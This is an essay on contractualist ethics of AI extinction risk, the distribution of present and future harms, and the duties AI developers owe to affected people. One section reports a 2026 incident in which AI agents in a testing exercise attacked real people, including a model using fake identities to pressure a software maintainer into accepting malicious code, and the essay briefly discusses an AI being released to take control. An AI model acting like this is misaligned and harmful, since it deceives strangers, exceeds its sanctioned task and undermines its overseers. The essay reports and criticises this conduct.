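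Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, raises a similar problem with a case from Michael Otsuka. A government can avert a disaster either by a method that will cause Bob Johnson of Florida to lose a leg, or by releasing dust over California that will kill the one resident, among forty million, with a certain genetic predisposition. On the usual ex ante reading, each Californian's one-in-forty-million risk of death gives them too weak a complaint to outweigh Bob's, so the government should release the dust even though one person will die. Steuwer objects that the person with the predisposition is certain to die if the dust is released, and that our not knowing who she is shouldn't weaken her complaint. He would keep the ex ante reading but discount a complaint only where chance has yet to decide who the victim is, as when a roulette wheel picks one Californian at random.

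Ex post contractualists avoid these results, but they seem to forbid much of ordinary life. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, so about ten of them will be hurt. Losing an arm is worse than missing a holiday, so ex post contractualists who compare these burdens must ground the planes. For the same reason, they would have to ban a popular AI model that exposed a billion users to an equally small risk of death, even if every user gained from it on balance.

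One way to soften the ex post reading is to discount harms that may not happen to anyone. In another of Steuwer's cases, a separate gun points at each of the forty million Californians, and each gun has a one-in-forty-million chance of firing. There is a 63% chance that at least one person dies. An ex post contractualist can give "the worst-off Californian", whoever that turns out to be, a complaint worth 63% of a complaint against certain death. Discounting helps with rare accidents but not with air travel, where someone is almost certain to be hurt.

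### When everyone lives or dies together

Most of this disagreement disappears when the harm is extinction. If an AI system has a 5% chance of killing everyone, each person has a 5% chance of death ex ante. Ex post, the worst-off and best-off people also have the same 5% chance of dying, because they would die in the same event. Each person therefore has the same complaint on both readings, provided the ex post reading discounts for improbability. There is also no hidden victim like Zeta, since everyone would be a victim.

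Suppose a different technology gave each of eight billion people a separate 5% chance of death. Around 400 million would die, and an ex post contractualist would treat their complaints as complaints against certain death. She would therefore find this technology much harder to justify than one with a 5% chance of killing all eight billion. This result is uncomfortable because the expected number of deaths is the same and only the second technology could end humanity.

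Some ex post contractualists give a possible victim's complaint its full weight, however unlikely the harm. Zameska (2025) works with a version of this view in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. It would make any chance of extinction very hard to justify, but it would also make a single flight over an inhabited island very hard to justify.

Contractualists also can't object to extinction on the ground that so many people would die. A 5% risk to eight billion people gives each of them the same complaint a lone islander would have against a 5% risk to her. Scanlon accepts that his theory covers only what people owe to one another, so a contractualist may still think the end of humanity terrible for reasons outside the theory.

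If everyone's prospects are alike, the decision works like a choice made for one person. Suppose everyone's life is worth 8 without a new AI system and 9 with it, but the system might kill them all. With a 5% chance of extinction, the expected value is 0.95 × 9, or 8.55, so releasing the system is in everyone's interest. The gamble stops being worthwhile when the risk exceeds one in nine, about 11%. These figures are invented, but the example shows that contractualism doesn't rule out a risk of extinction as such.

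Whether the risk can be justified also depends on the alternatives. If further testing reduced the risk to 1% and the delay lowered the value of the benefits from 9 to 8.9, the expected value would be about 8.81. Everyone would then have a reason to reject the hasty release, even though it was better than having no AI system. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (Scharding, 2021) adds that people differ in their attitudes to risk, so some could reasonably reject a gamble that others would accept. A cautious person may not want a 5% chance of death for herself and her children, even if accepting it has the higher expected value.

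### When some gain more than others

In reality the benefits would be uneven. A farmer whose life is worth 8 points might gain nothing from the system. A 5% risk would mean an expected loss of 0.4 points for her, while someone who expected to benefit would lose 0.55 points if the release did not go ahead. The farmer's complaint is therefore weaker, and she can't reasonably reject the release. Her complaint becomes the stronger one when the risk passes about 6%, roughly half the limit that applied when everyone gained equally.

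The result changes again if we include a seriously ill patient. Suppose her life is worth only 2 without the system and 9 with it, because the system would certainly cure her if it didn't cause extinction. Even at a 40% risk of extinction, her expected gain from the release would be 3.4 points, while the farmer's expected loss would be 3.2. If contractualists may only compare people in pairs, the patient's complaint outweighs the farmer's, however many people are in the farmer's position. Older people may also have more to lose from delay than the young.

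It is hard to believe that one patient's cure could justify a 40% chance of killing everyone else. Partial aggregation avoids this result because it lets the number of people at risk count when their complaints are almost as strong as the patient's. The football viewers' complaints against Jones were not nearly that strong. This seems a good reason to prefer partial aggregation in any contractualist account of AI.

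Those who impose ordinary risks can also compensate the people they harm. Endörfer considers Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling debris. He argues that the airlines' activity may be permissible if victims like Jeb receive proper compensation, and that ex ante contractualists can't explain why Jeb should get more than the tiny sum his risk was worth beforehand. Compensation might also help a worker who loses her job to AI. But nobody would be left to receive it after an extinction, so anything a developer offers in return for that risk has to reach people in advance.

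### Ten patients or a hundred million people

Contractualism, as applied so far, gives people at risk grounds for complaint against AI developers. But it also seems to imply that donors should spend their money on something other than preventing AI catastrophes. Curran argues for this conclusion against longtermists, who hold that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority because so many people may live in it.

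In her main example, a philanthropist named Arthur can pay to treat ten patients, who will almost certainly recover with treatment and certainly die without it. Or he can fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and his donation would halve that chance, to five in ten million. Multiplying the reduction by the population gives 50 expected lives saved, five times as many as the treatment would save.

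Ex ante, each patient gains almost a whole life and each citizen gains a five-in-ten-million reduction in the chance of death, so a contractualist who compares them one by one must pay for the treatment. To decide whether a partial aggregationist could add up the citizens' claims, Curran uses a test based on the work of Alex Voorhoeve. A weaker complaint is relevant to a stronger one only if you could permissibly refuse to save a stranger from the greater harm to spare yourself the lesser one. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across the road, and there is a minute chance that a car will kill him if he crosses. He must still cross to help the child. The citizens' complaints concern a risk as small as Harry's, so a partial aggregationist can't add them up against the patients' complaints.

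The ex post reading may seem more favourable to prevention. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) considers five doses of medicine that could either cure one dying man or protect five healthy people, exactly one of whom would otherwise fall fatally ill. The dying man has by far the strongest claim ex ante, but the claims are equal ex post because one person dies either way.

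Arthur's donation is different because nobody is certain to die without it. If each citizen faced a separate risk, he could expect about fifty of them to die without his donation, and he could point to those deaths to justify his choice to the patients. But an AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million or none. The ex post contractualist therefore has to consider 100 million complaints of death and discount each by 99.99995%, because the donation changes the chance of that death by only 0.00005 percentage points. The ten patients' complaints get almost no discount. If Arthur chose the patients, he could be nearly certain that nobody had died as a result, so Curran thinks that even a partial aggregationist should fund the treatment.

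An opponent could first ask whether the complaints are relevant, then add them up, and discount only the total. Since one complaint of death is relevant to another, the citizens would win. Curran replies with the example of an island with one inhabitant beneath a proposed flight path. If the inhabitant's complaint of death counted at full strength when we decide which complaints are relevant, the passengers' convenience would never count, and nobody could fly over the island however small the risk.

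Her argument requires treating two policies differently even when they save the same number of lives on average. Zameska defends treating them differently for another reason. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one loaded chamber in six at someone, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Zameska would destroy the box, because the person facing the gun certainly exists and can demand a justification, while there may be nobody in the box. This reasoning weakens the claims of people who may never exist, but not those of people alive today who might die in an AI catastrophe.

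Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* reaches a similar conclusion about charity from the ex ante reading alone. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. The article starts from the case of Jones, whose serious harm outweighs any number of trivial ones, and extends the reasoning to risks of harm. In its example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. Removing the danger to the 200 would save two lives on average and removing the danger to Amy would save half a life, but Amy probably has the stronger claim. The article then argues that bed nets reduce some people's risk of death by far more than work to prevent extinction reduces anyone's.

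That last step is less secure than Arthur's choice, because a donor who buys bed nets isn't rescuing ten people who would certainly have died. Rethink Priorities grants that the nets go to a large pool of people and may reduce each person's risk by only a fairly small amount. So the contrast with AI safety depends on how much a donation can reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### Does a larger risk change the answer?

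Arthur's catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, far below the 5% or 10% that the median researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave to extinction or a similar outcome. An obvious reply to Curran is that complaints against a risk as large as the researchers' estimate can't be negligible.

Curran answers that the size of the risk matters less than how much anyone can reduce it. A donor who lowers a 10% risk by five in ten million gives each person the same benefit as Arthur's donation would. She is right, so the simple version of the reply fails. But she expects tiny reductions because people have little control over the very far future, and that reason is weaker for AI systems that companies are building now. She also allows that a large existing risk might give future people's claims extra weight, because they would be badly off.

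Rethink Priorities concedes that AI safety work "clearly beats" global poverty work, even for a contractualist, if the chance of extinction is high enough and the difference someone can make is large enough. It doubts that most people should think these conditions hold, partly because a common assumption is that efforts to prevent extinction might reduce the risk by one in 10,000.

Curran's own test helps show how large the reduction would have to be. Harry should probably still cross the road at a one-in-10,000 risk of death, but at one in 100, many people would consider crossing heroic rather than required. If so, a measure that reduced everyone's risk of extinction by one percentage point would give them complaints relevant to those of Arthur's patients. A partial aggregationist could then count all eight billion people, who would vastly outnumber the ten patients. Amy's case suggests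 a stricter standard, because a 1% risk there doesn't seem to count against a 50% one, but Rethink Priorities explains that verdict less fully than Curran explains hers.

A single donor is very unlikely to reduce the risk by a percentage point. A leading developer or a powerful government might, although nobody has shown that any particular safety programme would do so. A contractualist who refuses to add up different people's claims would still choose the ten patients, and would also have to neglect much of the work that protects people from rare natural disasters. Curran sees that this could count against contractualism as easily as against longtermism. She thinks a plausible theory should save people like Jones and also permit work on catastrophic risks, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

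### Imposing a risk and failing to prevent one

Arthur isn't building the AI system that threatens the country. Curran limits her argument to beneficence, the duty to help, and Rethink Priorities remarks that causing harm is, if anything, harder to justify than failing to prevent it. A driver can't justify leaving faulty brakes unrepaired by saying the money would save more people if spent on bed nets. Likewise, a developer whose system endangers the public can't justify skipping a safety test by saying the money could treat ten patients.

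The competing claims are different too. When a developer delays a release to test a model, the people with complaints against the delay are usually customers, investors and anyone else who would have benefited sooner. Some of them may be seriously ill, and their claims can be as strong as those of Arthur's patients, but most would only have to wait for a better product. Curran's argument therefore applies most directly to how donors and governments should divide money between AI safety and other ways of helping people. It has much less force against a demand that developers show their systems to be safe before releasing them.

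This reply has a limit, because contractualists also allow people to impose very small risks for modest benefits. If planes may fly over the lone islander, a developer may expose her to an equally small chance of death from AI in return for a similar benefit. The fact that everyone else would die with her does not change her complaint on either the ex ante or the discounted ex post reading. A developer that could show its system had only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction could probably justify the risk to each person. If the chance were several per cent, the developer would need to show that each person stood to gain a great deal, or that others would lose even more without the system. It would also need to show that no safer way of building the system would have served them better.

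## People harmed now, everyone alive and future generations

The complaints considered so far have mostly been those of people alive today who might die in a future disaster. Advocates of AI safety also point to people whom existing systems already harm, and to people who will be born only if humanity survives. A policy that helps one of these groups may do little for the others, so a government that accepts a duty of care still has to decide whom to protect first.

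### People harmed by systems in use

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms already happening. In one preliminary study they cite, OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. In 2023 a US court fined a lawyer $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Jecker and colleagues also point to Mozambique, where about 90% of people have no internet access. The average household there produces no digital data, so developers may build systems without considering its needs.

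The case for prioritising people harmed now doesn't depend on a forecast. They exist, and many of them were already badly off before they were harmed. Contractualists can add Curran's argument for treating the ten patients. However, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) lists scams, blackmail and non-consensual imagery among the harms that have already appeared, and warns that data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

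Some critics add that warnings of catastrophe serve the AI industry. Jecker and colleagues see a conflict of interest when companies that profit from AI also lead the debate on its ethics. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, published a related criticism in its 2025 position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Müller and Spielkamp argue that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because the company keeps making profits unless AI becomes uncontrollable, and then nobody will be left to care about profits. A rule against discriminatory hiring software, by contrast, could cost the company money as soon as next year.

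*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by calling for more research. In Kayser-Bril's account, AI executives play up a future danger so that present ones look small. His evidence is mostly about timing. In 2021, the European Commission's list of AI risks did not include the collapse of society. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry leaders' warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules. A few months later, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

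This sequence fits his theory, but it also fits a simpler one in which ChatGPT alarmed politicians and companies lobbied against regulation as they usually do. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives planned the strategy together. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger called the idea of a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because the concern is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. A self-serving warning can still be true. Warning that your product could kill everyone is also a risky way to avoid regulation, and Amodei has asked for mandatory tests that could block his own company's releases.

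### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The claim that extinction talk diverts attention from immediate harms is easier to test than claims about executives' motives. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

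As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, whereas distraction should have reduced concern about those harms. The 0.12-point increase was not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested.

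One result does point towards distraction. In the second study, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after adjustment the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third study, the corresponding ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

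*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst with every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children did best. Warnings about extinction don't seem to easily distract the public from other concerns about AI.

Concern about extinction might still distract legislators and donors from present harms. Participants in the experiments read five headlines in one sitting, which can't show how years of coverage affect a parliament's agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments also leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the Future of Life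 Institute received over $600 million in 2024 for work on existential risk from AI. These figures don't show where the money would have gone otherwise. A donor worried about extinction might have funded work on pandemics rather than on biased hiring software.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that attention to one problem takes attention from another only if the total is fixed. Alarm about extinction could also persuade people that AI in general needs watching. He cites a review by Grunewald, who tracked several measures of attention and resources after the open letters on AI risk in spring 2023 and found that work on present harms gained during the rest of that year. As Häggström says, we cannot be sure the letters caused this, because too much else was happening, including the release of GPT-4.

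He thinks it matters more whether the existential risk is real. If it isn't, money should go to the harms that are real. If it is, a patient who gets biased medical advice today is also among the people AI could kill, so she has an interest in preventing both. Jecker and colleagues largely accept this, since they conclude that existential risk deserves serious attention alongside other concerns. They do object that it would be inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about nuclear weapons or drug-resistant infections, which they think are at least as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. But a government could remove the inconsistency by doing more about nuclear weapons.

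A more promising way to defend putting present victims first is to challenge the argument for catastrophe directly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* challenges one of the two main arguments for existential risk, that advanced AI systems would tend to seek power over humans, and concludes that policymakers are more concerned than the case warrants.

### Everyone now alive

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that advocates of AI safety don't need to care mainly about the distant future, as critics often assume they do. If dangerous AI may arrive within a few decades, it could kill "you and everyone you know", and we don't need a theory about people in the year 30,000 to see why that would be bad. Alexander relied on a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. According to Häggström,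 many forecasts had shortened to less than ten years by 2024, and he suggested that people stop calling the danger "long-term".

Shulman and Thornley support this view with figures for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They describe a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Using the government's standard methods for valuing reductions in the risk of death, they estimate the benefit to Americans at $646 billion or more, of which about $517 billion would go to those already alive. The economist Charles Jones also leaves future people out of his estimate of what AI safety is worth.

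The 0.1-point reduction is a judgment, though Shulman and Thornley consider it a cautious one. AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the programme's cost, and the calculation doesn't estimate what that money would achieve alone. The calculation supports AI safety research as a cheap part of a larger package.

An advantage of this account is that it assumes little, since almost everyone agrees that the deaths of living people matter. But living people could also gain a great deal from AI. The longtermist philosopher William MacAskill replied to Alexander that people who care only about the present generation may decide that the benefits are worth the risk. If they expect aligned AI to give them very long and happy lives, and think the risk of disaster is small by comparison, they will want to build it faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores this reasoning in a 2026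 paper. Concern for everyone alive is therefore a good argument for making AI safer, but a less reliable argument for delaying it.

### Future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second. Survivors could eventually rebuild, but if everyone died, all later generations would be lost too.

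The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasts another ten million years, with a constant population and lifetimes of 100 years, about 500 trillion people are still to come. On that figure, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 500 million future lives in expectation, but only about 8,000 of the eight billion people alive now. Bostrom reaches a far larger number, at least 10^58, by imagining digital people run on computers throughout the reachable universe. With numbers that large, almost any reduction in extinction risk would outweigh everything else a government does.

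This argument requires a particular position in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. The "total view" holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing, so adding a happy person makes the world better, just as improving an existing person's life does. A person-affecting view holds that only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count morally, so someone born in 2100 into a world that AI has impoverished could have a complaint, but someone who is never born could not. Jecker and colleagues side with the person-affecting view, holding that people who never exist are not wronged by it.

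Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be terrible if it involved killing eight billion people. To isolate the second part, Torres imagines a superintelligence that convinces everyone, by good arguments, to stop having children. Nobody dies early, and humanity fades out over 120 years. Torres distinguishes three positions on whether anything bad has happened:

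| View | What is bad about a violent extinction | A voluntary and painless extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The suffering and early deaths, and nothing else | Not bad |
| Further-loss | The suffering and deaths, plus everything lost afterwards | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | The suffering and deaths, although the empty world that follows is better | An improvement |

Torres accepts the equivalence view, with some qualifications, but still sees very strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe because the dying would be so horrific. People who knew the end had come might suffer even more than victims of other disasters, since they couldn't take comfort in knowing that others would carry on.

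People can reject the total view and still think that extinction would destroy more than the lives of those who die. Torres mentions the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who points out that singing, friendship, jokes and most other things people value would disappear with humanity. Others would regret that the projects of earlier generations would never be finished. These seem good reasons to care whether humanity survives, but they don't scale with the number of future people, so anyone who relies on them has to give up Bostrom's enormous totals.

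That may be no great loss, because the totals would justify too much. Shulman and Thornley object that a government guided by them would have to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation after a disaster. No democracy would keep such a government in office for long. Müller and Spielkamp share Shendruk's distrust of precise-looking guesses, and add that multiplying such a guess by a near-infinite future leaves no room for the rights of people alive now.

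### Could concern for future minds endanger living people?

Bostrom's digital people raise another problem for the total view. If the aim is as much wellbeing as possible, it shouldn't matter whether the beings who enjoy it are human. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation of its own. If its members were conscious and happy, the total view could rank that future above one in which humans survive.

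*Suicidal Compassion*, published by AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026, turns this possibility into an accusation against utilitarians at AI companies. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, names the essay's author as Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, so the accusation comes from inside the safety movement. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of them lean towards utilitarianism. The essay observes that people with roots in effective altruism hold senior positions at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior.

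Hendrycks fears what the people he names would do if forced to choose, though he does not claim that any of them want humanity to die out. For example, voters might decide to keep humans in charge of every part of society. A utilitarian developer who thinks this will prevent a vast amount of happiness in the universe might then release an AI that shares utilitarian values and can take control, accepting some risk of human extinction.

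The evidence for this is thin. Critch's figure is one person's estimate, and it covers the whole profession, not the people who decide what to release. Membership of a movement is weak evidence of how someone would act in such a crisis. A utilitarian also has reasons to be careful, since nobody knows whether AI systems can be happy, and a badly designed one might fill the universe with things of no value. But the argument succeeds as an objection to relying on the total view, which protects humans only as long as nothing else could produce more wellbeing with the same resources. Arguments from rights and consent don't have this weakness, because they rule out killing people to make room for happier replacements.

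### One budget, three answers

Suppose a government has $1 billion and must spend it all on one of three projects. The effects below are invented, and the last column uses Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people.

| Project | Effect | Living people saved, on average | Future lives gained, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of medical and welfare systems already in use | Prevents 500 deaths, almost certainly | 500 | Few |
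| Research on controlling advanced AI | Cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 5 billion |
| A sealed refuge for a few hundred people | Raises the chance that humanity recovers from a collapse by 1 in 10,000 | Almost none | 50 billion |

Someone who puts present victims first would choose the audits, someone who adds up the interests of everyone alive would choose the research, and someone who adds up all future lives would choose the refuge.

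The first two disagree partly about facts. The research saves more living people than the audits only if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about one in 16 million, and a sceptic may doubt that anyone could know this. They may also disagree about whether to add up benefits to different people. A contractualist who compares people one by one would choose the audits even if she trusted every number in the table, because the research raises no one's chance of survival by more than one in 100,000. The choice between the research and the refuge depends much more on population ethics, because even a perfectly reliable refuge would do almost nothing for most people now alive.

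Alexander thinks that such conflicts between present and future people are rare in practice. To construct one, he had to imagine a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for people alive at the time, so the choice depends only on the effects on people not yet born. MacAskill is less sure that the agreement will last, because it could disappear as funding grows or the evidence changes. For example, it would weaken if AI progress slowed and the danger moved beyond the lifetimes of most people now alive.

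### Measures that serve all three groups

Mandatory incident reporting is probably the easiest measure to agree on. It would supply the missing data on scams and medical errors and reveal early cases of AI agents acting outside their developers' control. Outside testers with proper access to a model could check whether it gives racially biased medical advice and whether it can help make a pathogen. Tighter limits on what agents can access would protect organisations like Hugging Face from break-ins today and make it harder for a more capable system to escape later.

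Müller and Spielkamp favour fundamental rights impact assessments, which most obviously help people being harmed now. They also describe how human rights violations can weaken democracy until a society can no longer coordinate against existential threats. If they are right, or if Kasirzadeh is right that smaller harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, protecting people's rights now also protects future generations.

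People disagree more about halting superintelligence. Müller and Spielkamp reject the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and want governments to treat it as something they can promote or avoid, which makes a halt one of the options. People who count all future lives would accept a long delay for even a small reduction in extinction risk, while those who count only the living would have to weigh that reduction against the deaths of people waiting for cures AI might bring.

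## What developers owe to the people their systems affect

An AI developer's own product creates the danger, which puts the developer in a different position from a government deciding which group to help first. The developer may therefore owe people protection that a donor or a passer-by does not. It is harder to say how much protection it owes, and whether competition from less careful companies reduces that duty.

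### An attack on a software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. There were 19 such actions, of which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

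AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on and the developers' misuse filters off to measure the most the models could do. It admits that it did not revisit this choice quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system designed for monitoring the exercise live. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's general security system did not flag unusual traffic until 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible by legitimate means, but others misbehaved with correct instructions.

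In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people.

AISI owed the maintainer a test that couldn't reach strangers, or at least someone to watch it. It also owed the people affected an explanation afterwards, and it worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to notify them. Anthropic wasn't running the test, but it had trained a model that would deceive a stranger to finish an exercise. It owed AISI a warning about any such tendency it knew of, and an investigation once the tendency was discovered. It published one in October. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*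 (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs.

The maintainer would probably have no claim in negligence, which normally requires actual damage. Morally, the lack of damage matters less. Like the sleeper in the roulette case, the maintainer faced a danger that somebody else had created without asking. AISI's safety work complicates the comparison, because its tests exist to find such behaviour before more capable models reach the public. That is a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't justify doing so without live monitoring.

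### Why developers in particular

AISI had duties to the maintainer because it controlled the test. Anthropic created the model, knew more about it than anyone else and makes its money from models like it. Creation, knowledge, control and profit are the usual grounds for thinking that AI developers have special duties, and many developers have also made public promises about safety. We can test each ground by imagining a developer that lacks it.

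A company that builds an agent on a model it downloaded owes care to strangers the agent might attack, because it decides what the agent can reach, even though it didn't create the model. Similarly, someone who keeps a tiger owes the neighbours a strong fence even if somebody else bred the animal. Duty can therefore come from controlling a hazard as well as from creating one, though creating the hazard explains why the duty falls on the developer and not on a charity with the same money and expertise.

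Anyone who creates a hazard must make a reasonable effort to understand it. If developers were responsible only for the dangers they knew about, a company could escape almost all of its duties by not testing its models. Developers must also tell others what they learn. Outsiders could not have searched Anthropic's internal records for further break-ins, for example. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search missed a set of transcripts, which turned out to contain a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, found no other incidents as serious, and notified everyone affected by the four.

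The same duty applies when developers reassure the public. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that people who don't build AI systems every day badly misjudge how often neat theories about AI turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that if Amodei's experience gives him reasons to expect a good outcome, he owes the public a detailed account of them. This demand seems fair, since the people who bear the risk can't check an appeal to experience.

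A developer can also lose control of a model by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then copy and alter them. It has no duty to recall the model if it has no way to do so. But it chose to give up control, so it owed more care before publication than a company that can still switch its model off.

Profit seems to be the least important factor in whether a developer has a duty. A university that gives away a dangerous model must be as careful as a company that sells one. Profit matters more to who should pay, because a company that keeps the gains has little reason to object to paying for tests or compensating victims.

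A company that has never published a safety policy still has all these duties. Otherwise, a company could avoid them by promising nothing. A promise makes a vague duty more definite, and it gives people who relied on it a complaint if the company breaks it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. They would have a grievance if the company dropped that practice. The software maintainer probably never relied on any promise from Anthropic, so Anthropic's duty to the maintainer must rest on one of the other grounds.

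Some promises are specific enough to check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It reported in October that it had met the goal, ahead of a January 2027 target, though it had both set the goal and judged the result itself.

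A company can also rewrite its promises. Anthropic lists three versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision may be reasonable. Amodei says the company has repeatedly found its rules too rigid, because lines that seemed important in advance looked silly later. But anyone who relies on rules the company can rewrite depends on its goodwill.

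### How much care is due

Negligence law has one test for how much care is enough. In 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Under his formula, a defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if B < P × L.

Suppose a $50 million test would remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident. Due care requires the test if the accident would cause more than $500 billion of damage, because the expected loss would then exceed the cost of the test. For an accident that would cause $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is only $1 million, so the developer need not run the test. At $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $100 million and the developer must run it.

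Few tests remove a danger completely. If this one only halved the chance of the trillion-dollar accident, it would prevent $50 million of expected loss, exactly what it costs. If the chance without the test were only 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would fall to $10 million and the developer could skip the test. Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe differ by far more than a factor of ten, so a developer and its critics could both accept Hand's formula and reach opposite conclusions.

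The formula also leaves out who bears the loss. A company that saved $50 million by exposing strangers to an expected loss of $40 million would not be negligent under it. If the accident happened, the strangers would get no compensation. Hansson would object because the company keeps the saving while other people bear the risk.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it, but it can't lose more than it has. Suppose the developer in the example owns $20 billion in assets. A trillion-dollar accident would cost it $20 billion at most, so its expected loss from a 1-in-10,000 chance of one is at most $2 million. If it cared only about money, it would not spend $50 million on the test, even though the expected loss to everyone is $100 million. If the accident caused human extinction, the developer would pay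 nothing, because nobody would be left to sue.

American tort law lets people sue over injuries, but the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. He considers this the main weakness of tort law. In his summary of the article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he adds that victims must prove negligence, which is difficult if nobody, including the developer, knows which precaution would have worked.

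Weil would replace negligence with strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that courts already apply this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, because such activities are uncommon and remain dangerous even when done carefully. Strict liability would compensate the strangers in the $40 million case. It would also give developers a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require, but it would not raise the $20 billion limit.

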